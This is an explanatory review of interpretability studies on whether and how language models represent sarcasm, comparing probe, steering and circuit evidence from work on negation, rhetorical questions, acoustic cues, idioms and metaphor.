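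This makes it more plausible that a model represents Ann's intended evaluation, since keeping one speaker's feelings apart from another's is part of what that would require. But both directions concern what people feel, not what a sentence literally expresses.

### When the words and the feeling come apart

The study contains a few cases in which cheerful words accompany something bad. In one, a user says he feels really great, has just taken some Tylenol and is no longer in pain. The researchers varied only the dose, and the "terrified" vector was more active in the late layers at 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous dose, than at 1,000, even on the user's own words.

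Sofroniew and colleagues attribute the activity to the model's assessment of the situation, not to the speaker's feelings. The user is neither sarcastic nor frightened, although the pattern resembles sarcasm in combining a positive word with an underlying negative state.

In another example, even closer to Ann's, a user says that things in his marriage have been "really hard" in one version and "really good" in the other, then describes a big anniversary party in the same words. Late layers represented less happiness during the party description in the "really hard" version. Bad news can thus lower the reading on a cheerful sentence that follows it, even when the speaker is sincere. If a probe scores Ann's remark as less positive after the cancellation than after the upgrade, it may be detecting only this effect.

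The researchers also looked for emotions that a character hides. They trained a probe on dialogues that included characters concealing what they felt, and it picked the right emotion out of 15 in 76% of those cases, compared with 7% for guessing. They didn't trust the probe, because the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. They also found a representation of "deflected" emotion, as when someone stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally make people angry. This may be the closest thing to sarcasm in the study, but someone who hides anger doesn't want it to be noticed, whereas Ann wants her annoyance to show.

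### How a model reverses a meaning when the sentence says "not"

"Not a great start" also contains a positive word and conveys a negative judgement, but here the word "not" marks the reversal explicitly. This makes negation a useful comparison for sarcasm.

In GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues measured 27 negated words, such as "fail" in "You never fail". The sentiment value changed sign between the first and tenth layers for 78% to 100% of the words, depending on how they had found the sentiment direction. In Claude, text about "not feeling" an emotion activated that emotion's vector in the early layers almost as if "not" were missing, but the activity dropped to near zero by the late layers. It makes sense that the activity didn't reverse, since someone who isn't happy isn't necessarily sad.

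Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, traced how the reversal happens. They gave six open models 648 pairs of prompts that differed only in a word such as "not". For example, a model that reads "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" should prefer "mammal" to "frog". The models were right 92% to 97% of the time without the negation, but 45% to 58% of the time with it, about what guessing would give.

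Yet adding "not" shifted the models' preferences towards the right answer in at least 95% of the pairs. The models were processing the negation, but something else was outweighing it. The researchers traced the interference to attention heads in the middle and late layers, which promote words that often go with "amphibian" whether or not "not" precedes it. Cutting off attention to earlier tokens from a certain layer onwards raised accuracy to between 64% and 69%. (These are the figures for the best layer in each model, so they are somewhat flattering.)

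In Llama-3.1-8B, the calculation runs roughly as follows:

1. By layer 4, attention heads have copied information about "not" to the word that it negates.
2. Around layer 14, other heads bring a representation of the whole negated phrase to the end of the prompt. For "not gas", it promotes the word "solid".
3. The same layers also suppress the original concept, though less often.
4. Later MLPs turn the result into a specific answer, while shortcut heads around layer 17 push the other way.

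Zhou and colleagues tested whether models build the negated meaning or merely suppress the original one. They found words related to the negated meaning among the ten most promoted in over 80% of examples, and words related to the original meaning among the most suppressed in over 30%. An example counted if one such word appeared in any of nine layers, which is a lenient test, but equally lenient for both mechanisms. Models therefore seem to rely more on building the negated meaning than on suppressing the original.

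GPT-2, an older and smaller model, may handle negation with fewer parts. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) reports that patching repeatedly identified the same small set of attention heads.

GPT-2 has similar competing mechanisms for rewriting a sentence with the opposite sentiment. *How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?* (Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2026) used prompts such as "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is", which the model should complete with a word like "bad". Two attention heads in layer 10 make it more likely to repeat "good". A separate circuit of heads and MLPs combines "good" with the label "Negative" to produce the opposite. Adjusting the heads involved made the model reverse the sentiment more often.

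If sarcasm worked like negation, no single hypothesis about Ann's remark would describe the whole process. In negation, the vector at the negated word looks like the original concept with "not" added, which resembles tagging. The model then builds the reversed meaning later, while the original meaning still competes to determine the answer, as it could under coexistence.

The comparison with sarcasm is limited because Ann's sentence contains neither a "not" that attention heads can copy nor a label like "Negative" that indicates which sign the answer should have. The model would have to infer from the cancelled train that a reversal is needed, and none of these experiments tests that step. "Not" also reverses the literal evaluation itself, so a model needs to represent only one evaluation of the sentence to handle negation perfectly.

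### What would a sentiment probe read on Ann's sentence?

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on sincere film reviews and applies it to the full stop after Ann's remark. Suppose also that the model does keep the literal evaluation L and the intended evaluation I along separate directions. The probe's reading could then be any mixture of the two:

reading = aL + (1 − a)I,

where a is the weight that the probe gives to the literal evaluation. Since L and I are equal in sincere reviews, the training data can't settle the value of a. After the cancellation, L is +1 and I is −1, and the formula gives

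reading = a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1.

Changing a changes the probe but not the model. If a is 0.9, the probe reads +0.8 and Ann seems delighted. If a is 0.2, it reads −0.6 and she seems annoyed. If a is 0.5, it reads zero, which wrongly suggests that the model represents no evaluation, when it represents two at full strength.

Comparing the cancellation with the upgrade keeps the words the same, but a lower reading after the cancellation could still reflect the bad news rather than Ann's attitude, as in the marriage example. If the probe instead reads the colon before a chatbot's reply, the negative value may reflect the sympathetic answer the chatbot is about to give.

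## Has a representation of sarcasm been found inside a model?

Instead of measuring the sentiment of Ann's remark, researchers can look for the sarcasm signal itself.

The most convincing evidence would be a circuit that moves information about the train to Ann's words and reverses their evaluation, with each step confirmed by patching and ablation. Searches of arXiv and the wider web in October 2026 found no published circuit for sarcasm or irony, though they could have missed one published under another name. Researchers have studied some related abilities. *Tug-of-war between idiom's figurative and literal meanings in LLMs* (2025) traces how a small Llama model processes idioms, and Tsvilodub and colleagues found units that matter for tasks about other people's beliefs. The direct evidence for sarcasm is weaker and comes mostly from 2026.

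### A feature with "sarcasm" on its label

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each of a model's activation vectors as a weighted sum of a few of them. *SAGE* (2025), a paper on explaining such features, gives the training loss as ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣ|fᵢ|, where x is the original vector, x̂ is the rebuilt one and fᵢ is the weight on feature i. Minimizing the second term pushes most weights to zero.

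The autoencoder learns features without labels, so a person or, often, another language model has to work out afterwards what each one responds to. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, lists one from Gemma-2B, a small Google model, that GPT-3.5-turbo labelled "phrases related to wit and sarcasm".

The rest of the entry suggests that the label overstates what the feature represents. Of the ten tokens that the feature promotes most strongly in the model's output, six are spellings of "wit", such as "Wit" and "WIT", and four are spellings of "Sche", the start of words like "schedule". The feature also comes from the output of the model's first layer, so only one round of attention could have brought in context. It probably responds to a few strings of letters. People do mention wit and sarcasm together, so the label may fairly describe some passages that activate the feature,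 but Ann's remark contains none of those strings.

Even a much better feature could be labelled "sarcasm" for the wrong reason. One feature might respond to text about sarcasm, such as "She answered sarcastically", and another to sarcastic remarks, as "What a great start to the holiday" may be. A labeller who sees only the passages that activate each feature most could easily give both the same name. Ann's two stories would help tell them apart, because a feature that marks sarcasm should be active after the cancellation and inactive after the upgrade. A researcher would then have to ablate the feature to learn whether the model uses it.

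This is a single feature from an early layer. Later layers of larger models may contain better ones, but the method isn't guaranteed to find them. *Mood Matters* (2026), a paper on safety training, notes that some learned features may not be interpretable, depending on how sparse the features are and how accurately they rebuild the activations. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, surveyed 138 studies and found that differences in design, goals and experimental settings make it hard to draw conclusions about how well the method works.

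### Pushing a model towards sarcasm

Steering offers a more demanding test than a label, since it changes the supposed signal and checks what the model then writes. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, tried it on two Qwen models, a Llama model and a Ministral model. (They are a different team from the Liu and colleagues who built the dual-channel network.)

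For each language, the researchers took up to 500 sarcastic texts and an equal number of image captions, and recorded the model's vector at the last token of each. The steering direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

v = (m_sarcastic − m_caption) / ‖m_sarcastic − m_caption‖.

They then gave the model a new caption and asked it to continue the sentence, without mentioning sarcasm. At one layer, they added the direction to the vector h at every token of the prompt:

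h′ = h + αsv.

Here s is the typical length of a vector at that layer and α is the strength of the steering. The main experiments used α = 1, so the push was about as long as a typical vector. Another language model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, judged whether the continuation was sarcastic. The researchers used the same procedure for irony, idioms and metaphors. Their data covered six languages, but only four had suitable sarcastic texts.

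A push that large, in any direction, might make a model write something odd, and the judge might mistake the oddness for a figure of speech. To control for this, the researchers replaced v with random directions at the same layer, tokens and strength, and averaged three runs. In English, Qwen3-8B produced the intended figure of speech in 10.2% of its outputs without steering, 13.8% with random directions and 21.9% with the estimated ones, averaged over the four figures of speech. The estimated directions beat the random ones for every model and language.

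Steering, however, affected sarcasm much less than the other figures of speech. The table's second column counts the model-language combinations in which steering significantly raised the rate. The last two columns give average rates when the researchers took a direction from one language and used it to steer another.

| Figure of speech | Significant gains, same language | Rate without steering | Rate with a direction from another language |
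|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Metaphor | 21 of 24 (88%) | 32.2% | 49.4% |
| Idiom | 20 of 24 (83%) | 5.8% | 11.4% |
| Irony | 14 of 24 (58%) | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Sarcasm | 6 of 16 (38%) | 1.3% | 2.3% |

In English, Qwen3-8B's sarcasm rate was 0.4% both with and without steering. Stronger steering didn't help. In a test on 100 English prompts, the judge found no sarcasm at α = 1.5, and 72% of the outputs it could score for coherence were incoherent. Steering worked better on the larger Qwen3-32B, raising its sarcasm rate by 7.6 percentage points in English and 9.8 in Italian. Given a caption about two men with skateboards in the middle of the street and steered in the Italian direction, it wrote that they were acting as if "the whole world isn't about to drive into them".

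These results don't show that the models lack a sarcasm signal. It is harder to be sarcastic in a caption about a plush chair than to use a stock metaphor such as "the heart of the home" in one about a kitchen. The study also tested only writing, and writing sarcasm may depend on different activity from understanding it.

The result for irony is also relevant because the study defines irony as a contrast between the intended meaning and the literal wording. Ann's remark after the cancellation would fit both that definition and the one for sarcasm.

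### Sarcasm, or anything that isn't a caption?

The random directions control for the size of the push but not for what else v contains. An image caption neutrally describes a visible scene, such as a woman on the phone at a table. A sarcastic post is more likely to be informal, express an opinion and complain about somebody. Subtracting the average caption from the average sarcastic text leaves all of these differences in v, alongside any sarcasm. A model steered along v might simply become chattier and more critical, and so write something sarcastic now and then.

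Liu and colleagues checked this by replacing the captions with literal texts from the same datasets as the figurative texts. They tested the new directions on sentences from Wikipedia. The table gives the average gain over no steering, in percentage points.

| Figure of speech | Llama, captions | Llama, same dataset | Qwen3-8B, captions | Qwen3-8B, same dataset |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Metaphor | 4.8 | 6.0 | 5.8 | −1.8 |
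| Idiom | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| Irony | −0.2 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 13.5 |
| Sarcasm | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The amount of sarcasm barely changed with either kind of direction, so we can't tell from this check how much of the original sarcasm direction was topic and style. In a second check, with Qwen3-8B and directions from other languages, the sarcasm rate fell from 0.5% to zero.

The irony result for Qwen3-8B is probably the study's best evidence for a direction related to irony itself. Taking the literal texts from the same dataset as the ironic ones should make the direction reflect less of the difference between tweets and captions, and it raised the gain from 2.3 points to 13.5. But Llama showed no comparable gain, and even within one dataset, ironic and literal posts may differ in topic.

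Another test in the study suggests that much of the steering effect isn't specific to any one figure of speech. The researchers built a direction for each figure by averaging the directions of the other figures, so the one for sarcasm came from idioms, metaphors and irony. On English and Chinese prompts, these mismatched directions raised the average rate of the intended figure from 16.1% to 22.8%. The matching directions raised it to 25.3%, so nearly three-quarters of the gain was possible without any examples of the intended figure. All of these directions used captions as the contrast, so they may well share a component that represents little more than the difference from captions.

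The researchers tried a cleaner contrast for metaphor, using pairs of metaphorical and literal sentences that DeepSeek wrote to have roughly the same meaning, such as "His words were daggers to her heart" and "His words deeply hurt her emotionally". A direction from 50 English pairs raised Qwen3-8B's rate of English metaphors from 30% to 76%, compared with 66% for the caption-based direction. They didn't try this for sarcasm, although iSarcasmEval's literal rewordings would provide ready-made pairs.

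### One sarcasm direction or several?

Suppose that a probe trained on sarcastic tweets also works on sarcastic forum posts. It would be tempting to conclude that the model has a single sarcasm direction and that the probe has found it. Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, show why that conclusion could be wrong. (Two of them also worked on the steering study, but none of them is the Yao of the chain of contradiction.)

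Research on rhetorical questions is evidence about sarcasm by analogy, because the two are related but many rhetorical questions aren't sarcastic. A rhetorical question such as "Who would ever agree with this?" looks like a request for information but works as a criticism.

The researchers used 4,997 questions from Twitter and 971 from Reddit, which people had labelled as rhetorical or informational. They trained probes on the last-token vectors of several models, mainly Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, and measured them by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen rhetorical question a higher score than a randomly chosen informational one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probes reached about 0.85 to 0.9 on Twitter and 0.8 to 0.85 on Reddit. Probes trained on one site and tested on the other still scored about 0.7 to 0.8.

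But the probes from the two sites pointed in rather different directions, with cosine similarities of around 0.2 to 0.4. They also differed in which questions they scored as most rhetorical. Yao and colleagues took the top 20% of questions according to each probe and divided the number in both groups by the number in at least one. This overlap was often below 0.2.

On the Reddit test set of 484 questions, the top 20% is about 97 questions. An overlap of 0.2 means that the two groups share about 32 of them. Two random rankings would share about 19, for an overlap of 0.11. The probes agreed on the clearest cases only somewhat more than chance would predict.

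The questions that each probe ranked highest suggest why. The Reddit probe gave its highest ranks to long passages in which a writer uses rhetorical questions to organise an argument, such as asking "But what does it accomplish?" and answering "Nothing". The Twitter probe ranked short, abrupt questions such as "Wait, what?" highest. People had labelled the Reddit text it ranked second as a real request for information. Rankings could also differ between two probes on the same site. On Reddit, the difference between the two class averages separated the questions almost as well as a trained probe did, but the overlap between their top-ranked questions was only about 0.25.

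The researchers conclude that models represent rhetorical questions along several directions that emphasise different cues. They warn against treating good accuracy or successful transfer between datasets as evidence of a single shared direction. When they added the difference between the Twitter averages to Qwen3-32B's activations, its follow-up questions became more rhetorical. This steering result isn't evidence of a single direction either, because a different direction might have had the same effect.

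There is another way to read the low cosine similarities. The model may have one direction c for rhetorical questions, while each probe also picks up cues peculiar to its training data:

d₁ = c + e₁ and d₂ = c + e₂.

If the extra parts e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular to c and to each other, and the two probes have equal length, a cosine of 0.3 means that c makes up 30% of each probe's squared length. The probes would look badly misaligned even though the model had only one direction for the property. Averaging directions from many datasets should reduce the extra parts. In the steering study, the average of the directions from other languages did at least as well as a language's own direction in 15 of 24 cases. But an average also keeps any irrelevant difference the datasets share, such as the contrast with captions.

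The warning seems likely to apply to sarcasm, which takes forms as different as Ann's false praise, an understatement about a flooded kitchen and a pointed question about cake. A probe trained on one form may detect exaggerated praise and a probe trained on another may detect reproach, yet both may score well on a mixed test. Ablating the direction found by one probe might then leave the model able to recognise sarcasm using the other direction.

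### Near-perfect on synthetic sarcasm

A probe or a model can also score well without detecting any kind of sarcasm. Mahato, Mishra and Ghosh (2026) report in the abstract of *LLMs in Sarcasm Detection?* that models reached near-perfect accuracy on synthetic data but did no better than random guessing on "organic human speech". They attribute the difference to the models' reliance on shortcuts, citing the geometry of the models' hidden states, an entropy analysis and causal interventions.

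Entropy here measures how unpredictable a text is. If a model assigns probability p to each possible next token, the entropy at that point is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

which is the average surprisal. Generated text tends to have low entropy because it sticks to likely continuations. According to Mahato and colleagues, the models exploited this statistical signature and missed the pragmatic cues that irony depends on.

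It's unclear why predictability would help to separate sarcastic texts from sincere ones, since both could be synthetic. A generator asked for sarcasm may reuse a few formulas, such as "Oh, fantastic, another…", which would make its sarcastic texts easier to predict than its sincere ones. Or a dataset may pair synthetic sarcasm with sincere text written by people. The abstract doesn't explain this or name the models, datasets or interventions.

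If this explanation is right, the result is the most direct evidence so far for the shortcut hypothesis, because it draws on the models' behaviour as well as on measurements and interventions inside them. The shortcut would also be cruder than the ones considered earlier, because the model would be reacting to signs that a machine wrote the text rather than to a phrase that people say sarcastically, such as "What a great…".

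The result can't hold for every model and every human text, since GPT-4 Turbo scored above chance on forum debates. A shortcut in one task also doesn't prove that a model has no better representation of sarcasm. Training on synthetic labels favors the easiest cue that fits them, so a classifier could rely on predictability even if the underlying model represented the speaker's intention.

The finding casts doubt on experiments that rely on synthetic stories, including those by Kang and by Tsvilodub and colleagues. If the sarcastic stories are even slightly more predictable than the sincere ones, a probe can separate them perfectly and still fail on human sarcasm. Testing the probe on sarcasm written by people is an easy and obvious way to check for this.

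### Changing two features of a voice

A shortcut is easier to see in speech because researchers can change how someone sounds without changing the words. In *When Models Hear What They Expect*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni, which accept both text and sound. They used 1,202 clips from English-language sitcoms and 2,705 from Chinese stand-up comedy. About half the clips in each set were sarcastic.

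The researchers tested the models with a transcript alone and with the transcript plus the recording. For Qwen3-Omni in English, adding the recording increased false alarms by 9.8% of all clips and reduced missed sarcasm by 7.5%. In Chinese, false alarms rose by 8.6% and misses fell by 9.7%. Audio therefore did help the model detect true sarcasm, contrary to the claim in the paper's abstract. But it mainly made Qwen3-Omni more likely to answer "sarcastic", which lowered its accuracy by 2.3 percentage points in English and raised it by 1.1 in Chinese.

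To find out what caused the false alarms, Chen and colleagues measured 66 acoustic features. Real sarcasm in the sitcoms tended to be louder, longer and lower in pitch than sincere speech. Real sarcasm in the Chinese clips had more total pausing and more rises and falls in pitch. The sincere clips that the models wrongly called sarcastic had higher pitch and more frequent or irregular pauses. In English, real sarcasm had lower pitch, the opposite of what these errors showed.

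The researchers then took other sincere clips that the models had classified correctly, raised the pitch by 8.8%, and lengthened the pauses. In English, the models then misclassified 34% to 61% of the clips as sarcastic, depending on the model and on whether it received the full recording or a filtered version without recognisable words. In Chinese, the range was 19% to 41%. Lowering the pitch and shortening the pauses in sincere clips that the models had misclassified as sarcastic corrected 30% to 56% of the errors. The same edits had a smaller effect on Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, changing 5% to 17% of its answers.

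These experiments are good evidence that pitch and pauses affect the models' judgments, but the percentages probably overstate the effect. The main test used only clips that the models had judged correctly, so any disturbance could only add errors. The reverse test has the same problem, because it used only clips that the models had judged incorrectly. An equally large edit to another feature of the voice would show how much of the change is specific to pitch and pauses.

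The new answers also may not all have been mistakes. The edited clips kept their original "sincere" labels, but people might hear some of them as sarcastic too. In earlier experiments that the paper cites, changes to pitch and duration made listeners more likely to hear sarcasm. The researchers used software to check that the edited clips remained intelligible, but a clip can be intelligible and still sound sarcastic.

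The researchers examined the models' audio encoder, the part that turns sound into vectors. They found the axis that best separated real sarcasm from correctly classified sincere speech, then placed the false alarms on it. These fell near the middle, even though their measured acoustic features were much closer to those of sincere speech. The researchers take this to mean that the confusion begins in the encoder, before the language model combines sound with words. Part of the effect could come from the method, because they fitted the axis without the false alarms, and an axis fitted in a space with many dimensions usually separates the examples used to fit it better than new ones.

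Qwen3-Omni's written reasoning suggests that the model compares words with voice. In one false alarm, the reasoning included the phrase "clear contradiction between words and tone". This resembles a listener noticing that Ann's cheerful words don't fit her situation, and it could involve a representation of the literal evaluation. But the model's descriptions of tone were unreliable. For one edited Chinese clip, its output described the voice as "light, cheerful, amused" given the full recording, but mentioned "forced laughter" given the filtered one.

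The speech study supports only a limited version of the shortcut hypothesis. These models give too much weight to a stereotype of how sarcastic people sound, which can outweigh a correct reading of the transcript. The full hypothesis also requires that the models don't represent the speaker's intention. Sensitivity to a misleading cue can't establish that, because a person who understands Ann well in writing may still misjudge her on a bad phone line.

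## What do the mechanisms traced for idioms suggest?

"Kick the bucket" can mean "die" or literally describe kicking a bucket, as Ann's remark has a literal and a non-literal reading. Researchers have traced both readings of the idiom through language models by intervening on the activations. These results are evidence about sarcasm only by analogy. A model can learn during training that the idiom means "die" and look that meaning up when the phrase appears, but Ann's annoyance depends on what happened to her train, so the model can't look it up.

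### Measuring two readings of one phrase

The more detailed study is *Tug-of-war between idiom's figurative and literal meanings in LLMs*, by Soyoung Oh and colleagues. They worked mainly with Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model whose 16 layers are numbered from 0. They started with 245 English idioms that people had rated as easy to take literally, and put each into a sentence that breaks off before revealing the meaning, such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". If the model continues with "old" or "sick", it is treating the phrase as being about death, whereas "angry" indicates a literal kick.

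To find such words for every idiom, the researchers had a larger Llama model write a figurative paraphrase ("He would die because he was so") and a literal one ("He would kick the container because he was so"). They compared its predictions for the next word after each. The 20 words that the figurative paraphrase favoured most became the set C_f, and the 20 that the literal one favoured most became C_l. The two readings of a sentence s then have the scores

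F(s) = Σ P(w | s) over the words in C_f,

L(s) = Σ P(w | s) over the words in C_l.

The effect of an intervention is the change it makes to F or L. Some of the changes in the paper are larger than 1. A difference between two probabilities can't be larger than 1, so the reported figures must be on another scale, but they are still useful for comparing interventions.

Oh and colleagues kept only the 110 idioms for which the small model favoured the figurative words after the ambiguous sentence and the right words after each paraphrase. They therefore studied only idioms for which the model already favoured the figurative reading.

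The literal score, L, may partly measure the meanings of single words, which is also a problem for sarcasm, as with "great" in Ann's remark. For "She was looking for a needle in a haystack because she was a", the literal set includes "straw", "hay" and "farmer". A model could favour those words just because "haystack" is in the sentence, without representing anyone searching through a haystack.

### Early layers look the meaning up

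To find where the figurative meaning enters, the researchers ablated one layer's MLP or attention at a time, only at the idiom's tokens. They replaced the ablated component's output with its average over all the idiom sentences, which removes information specific to an idiom such as "kick the bucket". Ablating the MLPs in layers 0 to 2 lowered F by 0.25 to 0.57 and raised L by 0.18 to 0.37. For attention, the contrast was largest in layer 1, where F fell by 0.36 and L rose by 0.43. After layer 4, neither ablation made much difference.

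Damage to early layers might impair the processing of any sentence, so Oh and colleagues repeated the ablations on the paraphrases. Ablating the MLPs in layers 1 and 2 lowered the scores by at most 0.11 for the paraphrases, compared with up to 0.36 for the idioms. For early attention, the figures were 0.08 and 0.36. Only the MLP in layer 0 mattered a great deal for every kind of sentence. The model therefore seems to do some extra processing for idioms in its first few layers.

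The researchers then ablated single attention heads and picked the 20 that most consistently lowered F and raised L when removed. Eighteen of these "idiomatic heads" are in layers 0 to 3. As a further test, the researchers copied the activations of these heads and the early MLPs from the idiom sentence into the literal paraphrase, and compared the result with copying randomly chosen heads and MLPs:

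| Parts copied into "He would kick the container…" | Change in F | Change in L |
|---|---:|---:|
| Idiomatic heads and early MLPs | +0.51 | −0.92 |
| Random heads and MLPs | +0.07 | −1.83 |

The first column is good evidence that the chosen parts carry the figurative meaning, because they brought "die" into a sentence about a container, while the random parts hardly did.

Oh and colleagues also say that the idiomatic heads suppress the literal meaning. I trust the table less than they do on this point, because the random parts lowered L twice as much. They explain that the literal reading depends on many scattered heads, so almost any disturbance harms it. That may be true, but it would also explain the fall of 0.92. The rise in L after the ablations is ambiguous as well. When "old" and "sick" become less likely, other words must become more likely, and "angry" is an obvious candidate even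 if nothing had been suppressing it.

### Two routes to the next word

The word straight after the idiom, "because", turns out to be important. From about layer 4, its vector resembles the figurative paraphrase more than the literal one. The researchers patched the activations at this word, layer by layer, with activations from three other sentences:

| Source of the new activation at "because" | Change in F | Change in L |
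|---|---|---|
| Figurative paraphrase | Up to +0.01 | None |
| Literal paraphrase | Sharp fall | Up to +0.22 |
| A different idiom | −0.09 at layer 7 | No significant change |

In the last row, the patched-in vector comes from a different idiom and contains nothing about death or buckets, so the patch removes whatever information about "kick the bucket" was stored at "because". This weakens the figurative reading but not the literal one, so the literal reading must reach the end of the sentence some other way.

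When the researchers stopped the last token from attending directly to the idiom, L fell at layers 11 and 13 while F stayed about the same. When they stopped "because" from attending to the idiom, F fell and L rose. The figurative reading thus travels mostly through "because", while the literal one travels mostly straight from the words of the idiom to the last token. But "because" also carries some of the literal meaning, since a patch from a second idiom made both readings of that idiom more likely.

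For "He would kick the bucket because he was so", the whole process would go roughly like this (the layer numbers are averages over the 110 idioms and may not fit this one exactly):

1. In layers 0 to 3, attention combines "kick" with "bucket", and the MLPs turn the combination into something close to "die".
2. From layer 4, the vector at "because" leans towards "die".
3. Through the middle layers, that vector is the main channel by which the figurative reading gets to the final "so".
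4. Around layers 11 to 13, "so" also attends directly to the idiom, which brings in the kick. The model ends up preferring "old" to "angry", but "angry" is still in the running.

The coexistence hypothesis predicts the same pattern for Ann's remark, where interfering with one reading would leave the other usable. However, the direct route may carry only the words "kick" and "bucket", in which case the model would interpret the phrase again at the end of the sentence rather than keep a literal interpretation of it.

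### When the story settles the meaning

None of those sentences had any context. The published version of the paper, *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh et al., 2026), also covers idioms that follow context clarifying their meaning. The model uses this context starting in the earliest layer, and later layers revise the interpretation if the context conflicts with the meaning the model has retrieved. For example, if a farmer keeps tripping over a bucket and loses his temper, the early layers would still retrieve "die" for "kick the bucket", and later layers would shift the interpretation back towards an actual kick.

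The researchers then used the logit lens, which turns an intermediate vector into word predictions as if it came from the last layer. The attention outputs began to differ between literal and figurative contexts at around layer 8, and the MLP outputs at layer 10. This is consistent with the model using context from the earliest layer, because the logit lens detects information only once it resembles a prediction of the next word.

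### The same question in another model

In *Anatomy of an Idiom*, Gomes (2025) compared vectors inside Gemma 2-2B, a 26-layer Google model, rather than its next-word predictions. By layer 4, the vector at the end of "That was a piece of cake" had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the one at the end of "That was easy". For "That was a slice of cake" and other near misses, the similarity stayed below about 0.45.

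He then used path patching, which replaces the signal along a single connection between two components instead of a whole activation. Starting with the idiom sentence, he replaced the signals one at a time with their values from "That was a slice of cake". If a replacement changed the similarity to "easy" by more than a threshold, usually 0.004 to 0.008, he kept the connection in the circuit. Otherwise, he left the replacement in place. He did the same with "chunk", "cupcake" and "pie", and merged the four circuits.

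In the merged circuit, information passes between the words in layers 0 to 2, and the figurative meaning emerges in layers 3 and 4. Nearly all of this happens at the final word. That makes sense, since "a piece of" could still become a literal phrase such as "a piece of advice".

Gomes traced eight idioms this way and found that a few heads recurred across them. The table shows how much the similarity to the figurative meaning fell when he patched each of the four main heads. A dash means that the head had no effect above 0.01.

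| Idiom | Layer 2, head 0 | Layer 1, head 2 | Layer 1, head 3 | Layer 1, head 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kicked the bucket | 0.20 | – | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| A piece of cake | – | – | – | 0.15 |
| Hit the sack | 0.15 | – | 0.02 | – |
| Rocket science | – | 0.03 | – | 0.02 |
| Missed the boat | 0.09 | 0.03 | – | – |
| Pulling your leg | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – |
| Under the weather | 0.14 | 0.16 | – | – |
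| Faced the music | 0.09 | – | 0.09 | – |

Head 0 in layer 2 matters for six of the eight idioms, but it seems to store separate word pairings rather than detect idioms in general. An attention head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each earlier one, and attends most to the tokens whose keys have the largest dot product with the query. If all idiom words shared an "idiom direction" in this head, the query for "bucket" should match "missed" nearly as well as "kicked". Gomes found that its dot product is 72 with "kicked" and 10 with "missed", while the query for "boat" has a dot product of 70 with "missed" and 18 with "kicked".

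The entries are rather loose. When Gomes replaced "bucket" with "buckets" or "pail", the average dot product with "kicked" was still 66, so this head would respond to "kicked the pail" almost as strongly. Other components must rule that phrase out. They may do so partly through an effect Gomes calls augmented reception, in which early processing of an idiom's words changes how strongly they attend to each other later. Even changing "the" to "a" in "kicked the bucket" alters the query that "bucket" uses to attend to "kicked".

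### Where the two studies part

Both studies find that the figurative meaning forms within the first few layers and that a small number of attention heads produce much of it. The studies used different models, interventions and measures of meaning, which makes their agreement more convincing.

The two studies mostly address different questions rather than contradict each other. Gomes writes that the model keeps both the literal and the figurative interpretation open until the context makes clear which is meant. But he measured only similarity to the figurative meaning, so only Oh and colleagues provide evidence that the literal reading survives. His circuits are also based on eight idioms and on thresholds that he admits he chose partly by eye.

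*Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (2026) trained probes to tell idiomatic sentences from conventional ones. In Llama-3.2-1B, the distinction was weak in the early layers and clear only from the middle onwards. In Gemma-3-1B, it was strongest at the input and faded with depth. These results need not contradict the two previous studies, because representing that a phrase means "die" is different from marking it as an idiom. Llama could retrieve the meaning in layer 2 and represent the category much later, or only as a by-product. Similarly, a model might represent Ann's annoyance in one layer and a sarcasm signal in another, and the order might differ between models.

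### Metaphor, which needs some working out

Metaphor is closer to sarcasm than idioms are, because readers can understand a metaphor they haven't seen before. In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) gave seven models sentences such as "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry" and asked whether each was literal or metaphoric. Patching showed that the answer depended heavily on the activations at the full stop. In Llama-3.1-8B, this effect was strongest at layer 11 of 32.

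They then searched the vectors at the full stop for a small subspace, spanned by 16 or 32 directions, that would reverse the model's answer when they swapped only the part of the vector within it. Depending on the model, the swap reversed 64% to 84% of the answers on new examples. A subspace trained on eight kinds of adjective together worked better than one trained on a single kind. For adjectives of depth in Llama-3.1-8B, the general subspace had a success rate of 91%, compared with 34% for the single-kind subspace. The general subspace had more training examples, but when they equalized the numbers in a check with Gemma 2 9B, it still did at least as well for six of the eight kinds.

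There may be a general metaphor subspace even though there is no general idiom direction. The two findings are compatible because Gomes studied how one attention head matches words, while Li and colleagues studied the residual stream after the sentence. They also fit the difference between looking up an idiom, which requires a stored entry for each phrase, and working out a new metaphor, which requires a general method.

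The prompt contained four sentences labelled "literal" or "metaphoric", so the vector at the full stop could have held the upcoming label rather than how the model understood the sentence. Li and colleagues partly address this by using the same subspace while the model explained a word. The model then described the "icy" in "icy pavement" as "extremely cold and unfriendly". But this worked for only 12% to 47% of the literal sentences, depending on the model, and they had to make the push five times stronger.

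Chakrabarti, Johnson-Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models*, compared the same word in sentences such as "The weight crushed the box" and "The news crushed her hopes". They tracked how the word's vector changed from layer to layer and measured whether the changes followed one rhythm, such as a single jump, or mixed short jumps with slow drifts. In all five models, metaphorical words showed more of this mixing than literal ones, somewhere in the first two-thirds of the layers. Literal sentences that differed only in complexity didn't show this difference.

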